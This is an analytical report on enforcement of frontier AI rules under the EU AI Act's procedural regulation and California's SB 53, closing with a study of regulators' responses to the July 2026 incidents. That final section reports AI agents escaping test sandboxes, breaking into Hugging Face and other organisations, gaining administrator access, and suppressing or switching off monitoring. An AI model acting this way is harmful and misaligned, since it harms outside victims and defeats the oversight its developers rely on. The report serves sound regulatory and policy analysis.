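The provider itself receives the documents in that file that the preliminary findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the other documents unredacted, under terms that forbid them to share the contents with the provider. The provider must name these advisers to the Commission in advance and cannot choose its own employees. The advisers have one week after receiving access to ask for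 a version that the provider may see, which the Commission grants only exceptionally. Neither the provider nor its advisers can see the internal documents of the Commission, the European AI Board, the scientific panel or national authorities.

The arrangement protects other companies' secrets, which may be in the file because the AI Office sends similar questions to many providers. But the engineers who know the model best may be unable to read all the evidence about it. The outside experts then have to judge a technical claim without showing it to the people who could most easily explain or refute it.

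CCIA Europe objected from the opposite side, on behalf of companies whose secrets could end up in a competitor's case. It wanted access limited to people who need to know, and more time to oppose disclosure. A company that has submitted information gets one week to object if the Commission plans to disclose something the company considers confidential. If it objects, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision and disclose the information no sooner than a week after notifying the company. The final regulation kept both one-week periods.

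Uuk warned that if a business complains about a provider, the provider could retaliate by giving it worse access to the model, charging it more or ending the service. He asked for the complainant's identity to count as confidential information. The final text protects confidential information in general but does not mention the complainant's identity, so a business has to rely on the Commission's promise to treat complaints confidentially.

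### Closing, reopening and time limits

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a decision. It can reopen them later. The regulation gives several examples of when it might do so:

- requested measures have not worked
- the provider has broken its binding commitments
- the decision to close rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information
- the systemic risks of the model have changed significantly.

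CCIA Europe wanted reopening limited to cases with significant new evidence. The Commission dropped the draft's words "at any time" (quoted in PPC Land, 2026), but it introduced its examples of grounds for reopening with "including", so it may also reopen a case for other reasons. A significant change in risk is a real possibility because developers update their models often and people find new uses for them. Closing proceedings therefore means only that the company will not be fined for now.

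The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but opening proceedings restarts that period, as the earlier steps do. Suppose a violation ended on 1 September 2026 and the Commission asked for information about it on 1 March 2029. It could then impose a fine until 1 March 2034. Further steps could extend the period, but the ten-year maximum would end it on 1 September 2036 unless the case had spent time in court. CCIA Europe proposed that such steps pause the period instead of restarting it, but the Commission did not adopt the proposal. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and it can extend this period too.

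### How long a case may take

No provider had been fined under this procedure by early December 2026. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act gives some idea of how long a case can take. The Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X on 18 December 2023 and sent preliminary findings on 12 July 2024. On 5 December 2025, it fined X 120 million euros over the design of its blue verification marks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its public data. The case took nearly two years, including about 17 months after the preliminary findings.

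At that pace, proceedings opened in early 2027, perhaps against OpenAI or Anthropic, would lead to a fine around the end of 2028. The developer would probably have replaced the model by then. A case about systemic risk could take even longer, because the Commission can see a verification mark on a public website but has to test a model to learn whether it is dangerous. A fine for refusing to answer a request should be quicker, since the Commission would mainly have to prove that it asked and the company did not reply.

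One case is weak evidence of how long cases take on average. But even if the AI Office worked twice as fast, it would need about a year, which is too slow when a model on the market is causing serious harm.

### Keeping a model off the market before proceedings open

Article 5(3) of the European Commission's implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures against a provider before opening proceedings, including an order that keeps a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a violation at first sight.

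Article 5(3) does not limit how long an interim measure may last. It also does not require the Commission to hear the provider first or to open proceedings afterwards.

The power was already in the March 2026 draft. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes the draft as having the same grounds of urgency, the same standard of proof and the same example of keeping a model off the market. The consultation therefore left the substance of the power unchanged, although industry and campaigners had pressed for opposing changes.

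CCIA Europe asked the Commission to remove Article 5(3). It argued that the AI Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation grant such powers only for AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot go further than the law it implements. It also warned suspending one model could disrupt the many products built on it, and that an order might be technically unworkable for open-source models. If the power stayed, the association wanted a right to be heard and a requirement to show a "direct and immediate" risk.

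Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, strongly supported the power to impose interim measures but thought it too narrow. Many products depend on a single model, so harm from a faulty one can spread quickly, and suspending it is disruptive. He wanted the text to state clearly that interim measures can apply to models already on the market. He also called it arbitrary to allow them only before proceedings open, because investigations of complex models will take a long time.

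CCIA Europe's legal objection is serious. Under the EU treaties, an implementing act can fill in the details of a law but cannot add to it or amend it. The Commission based its regulation on two mandates in the AI Act, one for the arrangements for evaluations and one, in Article 101, for "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order, issued before any proceedings, to take a product off the market does not fit easily under either mandate. The regulation's recitals do not explain the power to issue such an order. In the Digital Services Act, by contrast, legislators wrote interim measures into the law itself.

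The Commission's best answer is Article 93, which CCIA Europe's response does not discuss. Article 93 already allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model without an evaluation or proceedings. On this reading, Article 5(3) creates no new power and only adds conditions for using an existing one urgently. One recital partly supports this reading, because it mentions that the Commission can request measures before it opens proceedings.

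An older competition case, *Camera Care* (1980), also helps the Commission. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures even though the competition regulation of the time did not mention them. The Court derived this power from the Commission's express power to make companies end an infringement. It required such measures to be temporary, urgent and open to court review.

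But Article 5(3) does not refer to Article 93, and it allows interim measures "including" a ban on supply, so it could cover orders that are not on Article 93's list. The Commission might struggle to punish a company that ignored an order based on Article 5(3) alone, because Article 101 makes it an offence to disobey a measure requested under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures.

The Commission could therefore defend an urgent order more easily if it presented the order as a restriction under Article 93 and also followed the conditions in Article 5(3). The provider would then have its rights under Article 94, including a hearing soon after the order if there was no time for one before. That would meet part of CCIA Europe's fallback demand. It would also reduce the problem that Uuk raised, because Article 93 applies both before and after proceedings have opened. The courts will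 probably settle the question only if the Commission uses the power and a provider challenges it.

### The ladder for AI systems

National market surveillance authorities follow a more orderly ladder for AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a period the authority sets, up to 15 working days.

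If the company does not do enough in that time, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict or prohibit the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. The deadline for objections is 30 days if the system breaches one of the Act's outright bans, such as the one on certain manipulative systems.

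A company on this ladder knows what comes next and has a short but definite chance to correct the problem before it loses its market. A model provider has no such assurance, because the Commission can choose among its measures and set its own deadlines. However, Article 79 requires the authority to act once it has found a violation, whereas under Articles 93 and 101 the Commission "may" act.

Both ladders can apply to products such as chatbots. Where the AI Office supervises both a chatbot and its underlying model, it has the same powers over the chatbot that national authorities have under this part of the Act. If a chatbot is dangerous, the AI Office could therefore evaluate it, demand a correction within 15 working days and then restrict it. This process is slower than an interim measure against the model, but its legal basis is much harder to dispute.

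## California's SB 53: incident reports and civil penalties

Unlike the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 has only one formal enforcement step, a lawsuit by the attorney general for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) requires developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, but it does not set a standard for how safe a model must be.

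### What large developers must publish

A large frontier developer must write a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks, publish it on its website, and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside testers, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of models it uses internally. The company chooses its approach to each subject but must describe it.

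The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

The company must also publish a transparency report each time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report contains basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarises the company's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the technical report that developers commonly publish with a new model, is enough if it includes this information. Anthropic supported the bill and told legislators that the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did.

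Transparency reports cover only models that a company has released, but a model can be dangerous while only the company's staff are using it. Large developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" they set.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 doesn't give any official the right to see it. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies.

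### Incident reports

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The Office is better known for coordinating the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
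- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count).

Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed. If a foreign government stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this law until it led to an injury or a catastrophe. The bill was broader in July 2025. Amendments set out in a California State Assembly committee analysis covered any theft of weights and required a report when a model first reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds. Legislators narrowed the definition in September, so the state is now less likely to get an early warning.

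If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the committee's September analysis, police can respond faster than the Office of Emergency Services, and the developer would still have to report to the Office within 15 days.

The Office must review every incident report from a developer and may review reports from the public. It can pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and from 1 January 2027 it must produce an annual summary without company names. SB 53 does not allow the Office to demand further information, inspect a model, order a correction or impose a fine. The Office can make rules only to accept federal incident-reporting standards that are at least as strict as California's. A developer that chooses to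 follow such a standard and then breaks it violates SB 53.

On 2 September 2025, the bill still sent incident reports to the attorney general, according to a California State Assembly floor analysis. Amendments three days later, whose dates appear in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), sent them to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The attorney general, the only official who can sue, therefore does not automatically receive the reports that might justify a suit. The Office may choose to forward them, but it must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.

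The attorney general can also learn of violations from whistleblowers. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who disclose a violation or a serious danger, but it protects only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The September amendments removed contractors from this protection, including the outside testers who may know a model's weaknesses best. Other California laws still protect employees who report violations.

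### The penalty clause

Under section 22757.15, a large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or submit a required document, or the document does not comply with the law
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework
- fails to report an incident
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The penalty must be "dependent upon the severity of the violation", up to the million-dollar limit. The attorney general does not have to show that anyone was harmed or that the company acted deliberately. However, a statement does not count as misleading if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

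SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a company with revenue of $400 million could illegally conceal a fatal incident without risking a penalty under the act.

The clause does not define severity or explain how to count violations. If a company released a model without a promised safeguard, published an incomplete transparency report and misled the public about both, a court could find three violations and impose penalties of up to three million dollars. It is less clear whether each further day without the safeguard would count as a new violation. Even if a court counted violations broadly, the total would probably stay far below the European maximum. The Commission could fine a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros up to 600 million euros for one infringement, and the company would have to commit several hundred violations in California to risk as much.

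SB 53 provides for no formal warning, cure period, corrective order, model evaluation or suspension. The attorney general can write to a company informally but does not have to do so before suing. A company that corrects a violation remains liable, although a court might treat a quickly corrected violation as less severe. On Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, the law has civil penalties but no formal steps below them and nothing above them.

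### The attorney general's general powers

Other California laws fill some of these gaps. The state's Government Code lets the attorney general investigate a company before suing it, using subpoenas for documents and testimony. The office could use these subpoenas to obtain the unredacted framework or internal test results. If the company refuses, the attorney general has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The power to demand records also does not clearly include a right to test a model.

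An investigation can stall at this stage. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its AI agents and accused it of obstructing his investigations. He alleged that the company had answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws on its title page, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and provides for penalties of up to 2,500 dollars per violation and for injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something). SB 53 leaves remedies under existing law intact, so the attorney general could probably treat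 a violation of SB 53 as an unlawful business practice and ask a judge to order the company to add the missing safeguard. That would give California something close to the Commission's corrective measures, but a judge would have to approve each order.

The state's Department of Justice, headed by Attorney General Rob Bonta, estimated that SB 53 would cost it about $2 million a year for eight positions and outside consultants. It told legislators that it could not do the work without extra money. The estimate included handling incident reports, a task that later went to the Office of Emergency Services. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta has also announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

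### How the maximum fell from ten million dollars to one million

According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*, the penalty fell to one million dollars from ten million in the original draft. The maximum did fall by that much, but the ten million was added after the original draft and applied only to repeated violations of the worst kind. The bill did not yet specify an amount when an Assembly committee considered it on 16 July 2025. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, then agreed to a scale based on whether the company knew about the violation and whether the violation was dangerous, meaning that it created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

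| Violation | Maximum in the July 2025 amendments | Maximum in the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing and not dangerous | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing but not dangerous, or dangerous but unknowing | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

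The September amendments replaced the scale with a single maximum. This lowered the maximum penalty for a company that repeatedly and knowingly endangers people but raised it for ordinary violations. Under the July version, a company that accidentally published a report late could have avoided a penalty by publishing it within 30 days of a notice from the attorney general. Under the final law, the same company could in theory owe a million dollars. The requirement to consider severity makes that unlikely, but the outcome now depends on the judgement of the attorney general and a court. Unlike New York's law, the final law also has no higher maximum for repeat violations.

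The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, CCIA and TechNet, objected to the single maximum. They argued that a million dollars was excessive for "a possible paperwork error", and that the attorney general should pursue only material failures. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation, twice the period in the July amendments. They had a point about accidental errors, which the July scale treated more sensibly. But their correction period would also have covered serious violations, giving companies a reason to delay.

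The trade groups also argued that a company may not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. The final law partly addresses this objection, because the initial report must include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer can file an amended report later.

Supporters saw the penalty as a way to make companies keep their existing promises. Anthropic argued that developers of increasingly powerful models might otherwise cut back their safety programmes to compete, and that the bill would make them publicly accountable for their commitments.

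In their September analysis for the California State Assembly, the committee's staff called SB 53's final enforcement provisions "much more lenient" than those of SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. If such a model caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty under SB 1047 could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat violation. The maximum for a first violation would therefore have been roughly $10 million or more, rising with the size of the model. SB 1047 would also have expressly allowed the attorney general to seek injunctions.

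Legislators also removed a requirement for annual independent audits, which would have started in 2030. Auditors would have checked whether a company had followed its framework and whether the framework was clear enough to judge compliance. In July, the committee's staff had compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect and concerned the company's compliance with its own framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, its system for classifying and managing dangerous capabilities. This meant OpenAI considered the model capable enough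 to help cause significant harm through hacking.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework by releasing the model without special safeguards. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework required these safeguards for models at that level, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

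OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, it had said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

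Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less capable model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

If the attorney general sued, a court would first have to decide what OpenAI's framework required. SB 53 does not specify whose reading should prevail when a framework is unclear. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project's reading. But they are also reluctant to penalise a company for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI.

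If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the case would depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy. Most of the evidence on that would be in OpenAI's records, so the attorney general would need subpoenas and technical experts. If the court accepted the Midas Project's reading and found the safeguards missing, OpenAI would have violated SB 53 even if it had honestly misread its framework, because the good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failures to follow a framework. An honest mistake could still reduce the penalty.

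The dispute also illustrates a weakness in letting companies write the standard. The attorney general can enforce a promise to use a particular safeguard at a particular threshold much more easily than a promise to take "appropriate" measures, so developers have a legal reason to write vaguely. They can also weaken a framework before releasing a model, as long as they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law basically asks a company to choose its own plan, change it when necessary and be honest about it.

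Still, SB 53 gives these frameworks legal force. Without it, OpenAI could have interpreted its voluntary policy as it liked in the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. Now a court can decide what the policy means, and OpenAI risks a penalty if its interpretation is wrong.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, no suit over GPT-5.3-Codex and no penalty under SB 53 had become public. The state's first annual reports under the law, due from January 2027, may not reveal whether the office looked into the complaint. They will cover safety incidents and whistleblower reports without naming companies, and SB 53 does not require the attorney general to report on complaints from outside groups.

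## The July 2026 agent breaches: how far Brussels and California went

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of outside organisations. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, for example by writing and running code. The European Commission and California's attorney general both responded, so the case is the best available comparison of their escalation ladders in use. By 6 December 2026, the Commission had requested information from both companies and was assessing their replies. California had investigated, subpoenaed and sued OpenAI.

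### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI announced on 21 July that an agent had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

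The complaint later filed by California's Attorney General describes hundreds of agents acting together for about two and a half days in the OpenAI breach. They ran on experimental models without the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public products. Developers often test models this way because refusals would keep testers from measuring what a model can do, but it leaves outsiders with little protection except the sandbox and the people watching it. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and by its own account it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. No court has yet tested these allegations.

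Both companies' agents escaped during tests, not while customers were using them. This creates difficulties under both AI laws, because the EU AI Act mainly regulates models that companies have placed on the market, and California's SB 53 requires reports of most kinds of incident only after someone has been hurt.

### From voluntary documents to formal requests

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews article, reports that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. This is roughly the order that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, although the Act did not require it.

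A formal request puts more pressure on a company even if the questions are the same, because an incomplete answer can lead to a fine. If a company leaves an embarrassing fact out of a document it volunteers, the Commission may have no clear ground to fine it.

Some press reports date the requests to August and others to October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed in an interview that the Commission had asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported the interview on 9 September, so the first requests must have gone out before October. Mätzler's date of 24 August fits this timing.

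Virkkunen did not name the companies that received those requests. She said the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

She gave more detail on 9 October, when she told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, she listed security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models, again without naming any company. Euronews reported the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, and it linked the requests to the summer's breaches.

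According to Stanciuc's summary, Bloomberg reported that the Commission wrote to both companies in October, asking for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. Bloomberg attributed the content of the requests to people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and received replies from both companies.

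It is therefore certain that requests went out in August and that OpenAI and Anthropic had received some by the autumn. The Commission has not said publicly when it first wrote to the two companies. They may have been among the August recipients, and some journalists probably dated the requests by when they heard about them. Or the Commission may have left them out in August because they were already talking to the AI Office, then written to them in October after finding their documents inadequate. The second explanation fits the reported questions better, because those were about particular breaches, while the August questions were more general. Mätzler's account of common questions for many providers also suggests that the August requests were not mainly about these breaches.

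### Whether the requests amount to an investigation

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the EU as "investigating" the two companies, but the Commission's spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that it had "only sent requests for information". The Commission is investigating in the everyday sense of trying to find out what happened. But it has not opened formal proceedings, and it can request information without suspecting a violation.

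Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January 2027. Such proceedings can lead to a fine. This report also relied on unnamed sources, and the spokesperson did not confirm it.

The Commission also consulted its scientific panel of outside experts. According to its page on the panel, the 9 October meeting was a special one on loss of control over models, model monitoring, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The page does not mention a qualified alert.

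An evaluation might not explain these breaches well. Evaluators could measure how good a model is at breaking out of a sandbox, but the Commission also needs to know who was watching the tests, what warnings they saw and why nobody stopped the agents. Most of that information is in the companies' records and their employees' memories. The AI Office cannot question employees under the rules on models, so it depends heavily on written replies.

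### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The largest legal obstacle to a case in Brussels is the AI Act's exemption for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some lawyers argued in October that these exclusions put the breaches outside the Act, because both happened during testing.

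According to the people who spoke to Bloomberg, the Commission might answer that the breaches could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. If the exemption covered everything that happens during development, that part of Article 55 would have little effect. A company could reply that this part is about faults introduced during development that cause harm after release, such as badly chosen training data.

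A court would also have to decide whether the models in the tests counted as new. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, before or after release. (Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.) If OpenAI's agents ran on an experimental version of a model it was already selling, the Commission could argue that the model was on the market and the exemption did not apply. OpenAI's position would be much stronger if the agents ran on a model from a new pre-training run. California's complaint refers to "experimental versions" of OpenAI's models, which could mean either. The guidelines do not bind the EU's courts, which could read the Act differently.

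The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Neither company intended its agents to attack anyone, so the argument that a test becomes a real-world test once the agents reach the internet is weaker.

Both readings have awkward consequences. If the companies are right, the Commission has the least power over a model before its developer has added safeguards or learned what it can do, which may be when the model is most dangerous. If the Commission is right, companies might avoid risky tests that would reveal problems, or might disclose accidents more slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed theirs, and the Commission has reason not to punish disclosure because it depends so much on companies' own reports.

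The Commission can postpone the dispute over whether the tests were exempt while it is only asking questions. Both companies sell advanced models in the EU, and the Commission may ask how they assess the risks of those models and keep them secure. The breaches are relevant to both subjects even if the tests were exempt. The dispute would be hard to avoid if the Commission tried to fine either company for the breaches.

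Timing would also complicate a fine. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when the duties of model providers already applied. Article 101, which contains the fines, did not apply until 2 August, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct that ended before then. The Commission could respond by focusing on weaknesses that continued after that date, such as a poor risk assessment that the company had not corrected. It could also fine either company for a misleading reply, which would avoid the timing problem and most of the argument about research.

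The question about victims in the EU probably has a legal purpose too. The Act defines systemic risk partly by its significant impact on the EU market. A breach that damaged a European company would make such an impact easier to show than one that affected only organisations elsewhere.

### California's investigation and subpoena

California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico article, reports that his office had been in contact about the incident from the start. Bonta was also watching whether the wider industry complied with state law on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights. The reported list did not include SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI.

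At the end of September, the California Attorney General's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. Its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), describes the subject as incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models, which is broader than the one breach.

Alabama demanded documents before California did. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) drew up a subpoena to OpenAI in August that defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" by reference to OpenAI's blog post about the breach and Hugging Face's technical timeline. Because the companies had disclosed the breach, state officials could begin with a fairly detailed public account of it.

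Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than seven weeks after he announced the subpoena and just under four months after OpenAI's own announcement. Neither SB 53 nor the older consumer laws required him to warn the company first.

### What the lawsuit alleges

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that its tests were secure and closely watched. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

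The complaint also describes unauthorised access to databases of widely used code, to public information websites and to foreign government databases containing health information. In another incident, agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Boone notes that Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

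According to the complaint, OpenAI recently told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta cites this figure to show that the Hugging Face breach was part of a pattern. An agent can escape its test environment without breaking into anything, so the figure is not a count of attacks on outside organisations. Judging how serious the pattern is requires knowing what happened in each case, but Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give him details of all the incidents it knows of.

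OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the breach the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He said OpenAI had cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. In his view, the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

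Anthropic's breaches support Pusateri's last point, and no similar California suit against Anthropic had become public by 6 December. That point may help OpenAI against the claim that its testing was unreasonable, since a court might ask what careful developers do. It helps much less against the deception claim, because other companies' breaches would be no defence if OpenAI told the public that its sandboxes were secure while it had evidence that they were not.

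Bonta kept up the public pressure after filing, writing in his 22 November newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling in the case had become public by 6 December.

### Why Bonta turned to older laws

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, but neither it nor the introduction mentions SB 53. A separate claim for SB 53's own penalties would normally appear on the title page, so Bonta is very probably not making one.

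SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because breaking another law can make a business practice "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, describes the suit as being about unfair and unlawful practices. Bonta could argue that OpenAI broke SB 53. That claim would fit the accusations in the introduction that OpenAI misled the public and failed to follow its own internal policies. But the introduction does not specify whether those policies include the frontier AI framework that SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow.

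The three laws differ in what the state has to prove and what it can obtain:

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | A failure to publish, to report or to follow the company's framework, or a materially false statement about certain safety matters | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | A substantial and unreasonable interference with the safety or rights of a considerable number of people |
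| Money | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation | The cost of removing the hazard |
| Court orders | None in the statute | An injunction | An order to end the nuisance |

OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the Hugging Face breach, the best-known loss of control so far, because the breach fits the law's definition of a critical safety incident poorly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and none of the published accounts mentions either. A model's deception of its developer can count without death or injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

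The remedies are probably another reason. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, and SB 53 does not provide for such an order. Even several penalties of a million dollars each would matter little to a company of OpenAI's size, whereas an injunction could require it to monitor its tests differently or keep certain models off internet-connected machines. A court could punish OpenAI for contempt if it disobeyed the order while it was in force.

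Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he considers unlawful. These may be difficult to calculate because OpenAI was experimenting with the models, not selling them. Bonta would have to argue that unsafe testing helped the company release later products sooner or more cheaply, or that customers paid for products partly because of misleading assurances.

The penalty of 2,500 dollars per violation is far smaller than SB 53's million, but the total can grow very large if a court counts each misleading communication separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about 302 million dollars against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at 1,250 dollars for each of more than 240,000 violations. A court could count OpenAI's assurances in a similar way, or treat a blog post that thousands of people read as a single violation.

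Deception is also easier to prove under the Unfair Competition Law. The state only has to show that the public was likely to be misled, and the company cannot rely on a good-faith exception like the one in SB 53.

Public nuisance is the less predictable of the two claims. The state traditionally used it against dangers such as polluted rivers and blocked roads. Bonta's theory is that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone whose computer is connected to the internet. He argues in the press release on the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from these experiments. A California appeals court accepted a comparable theory in 2017, when it upheld a nuisance judgment against former makers of lead paint. The companies had promoted the paint for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous,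 which may explain why Bonta's complaint so often accuses OpenAI of acting "knowingly".

But lead paint was already on the walls of identifiable houses, whereas Bonta has to persuade a court that future escapes are likely enough to count as a continuing nuisance. OpenAI can point to the safeguards it has added since July. The 80 alleged losses of control therefore matter to this claim even if most of them harmed nobody.

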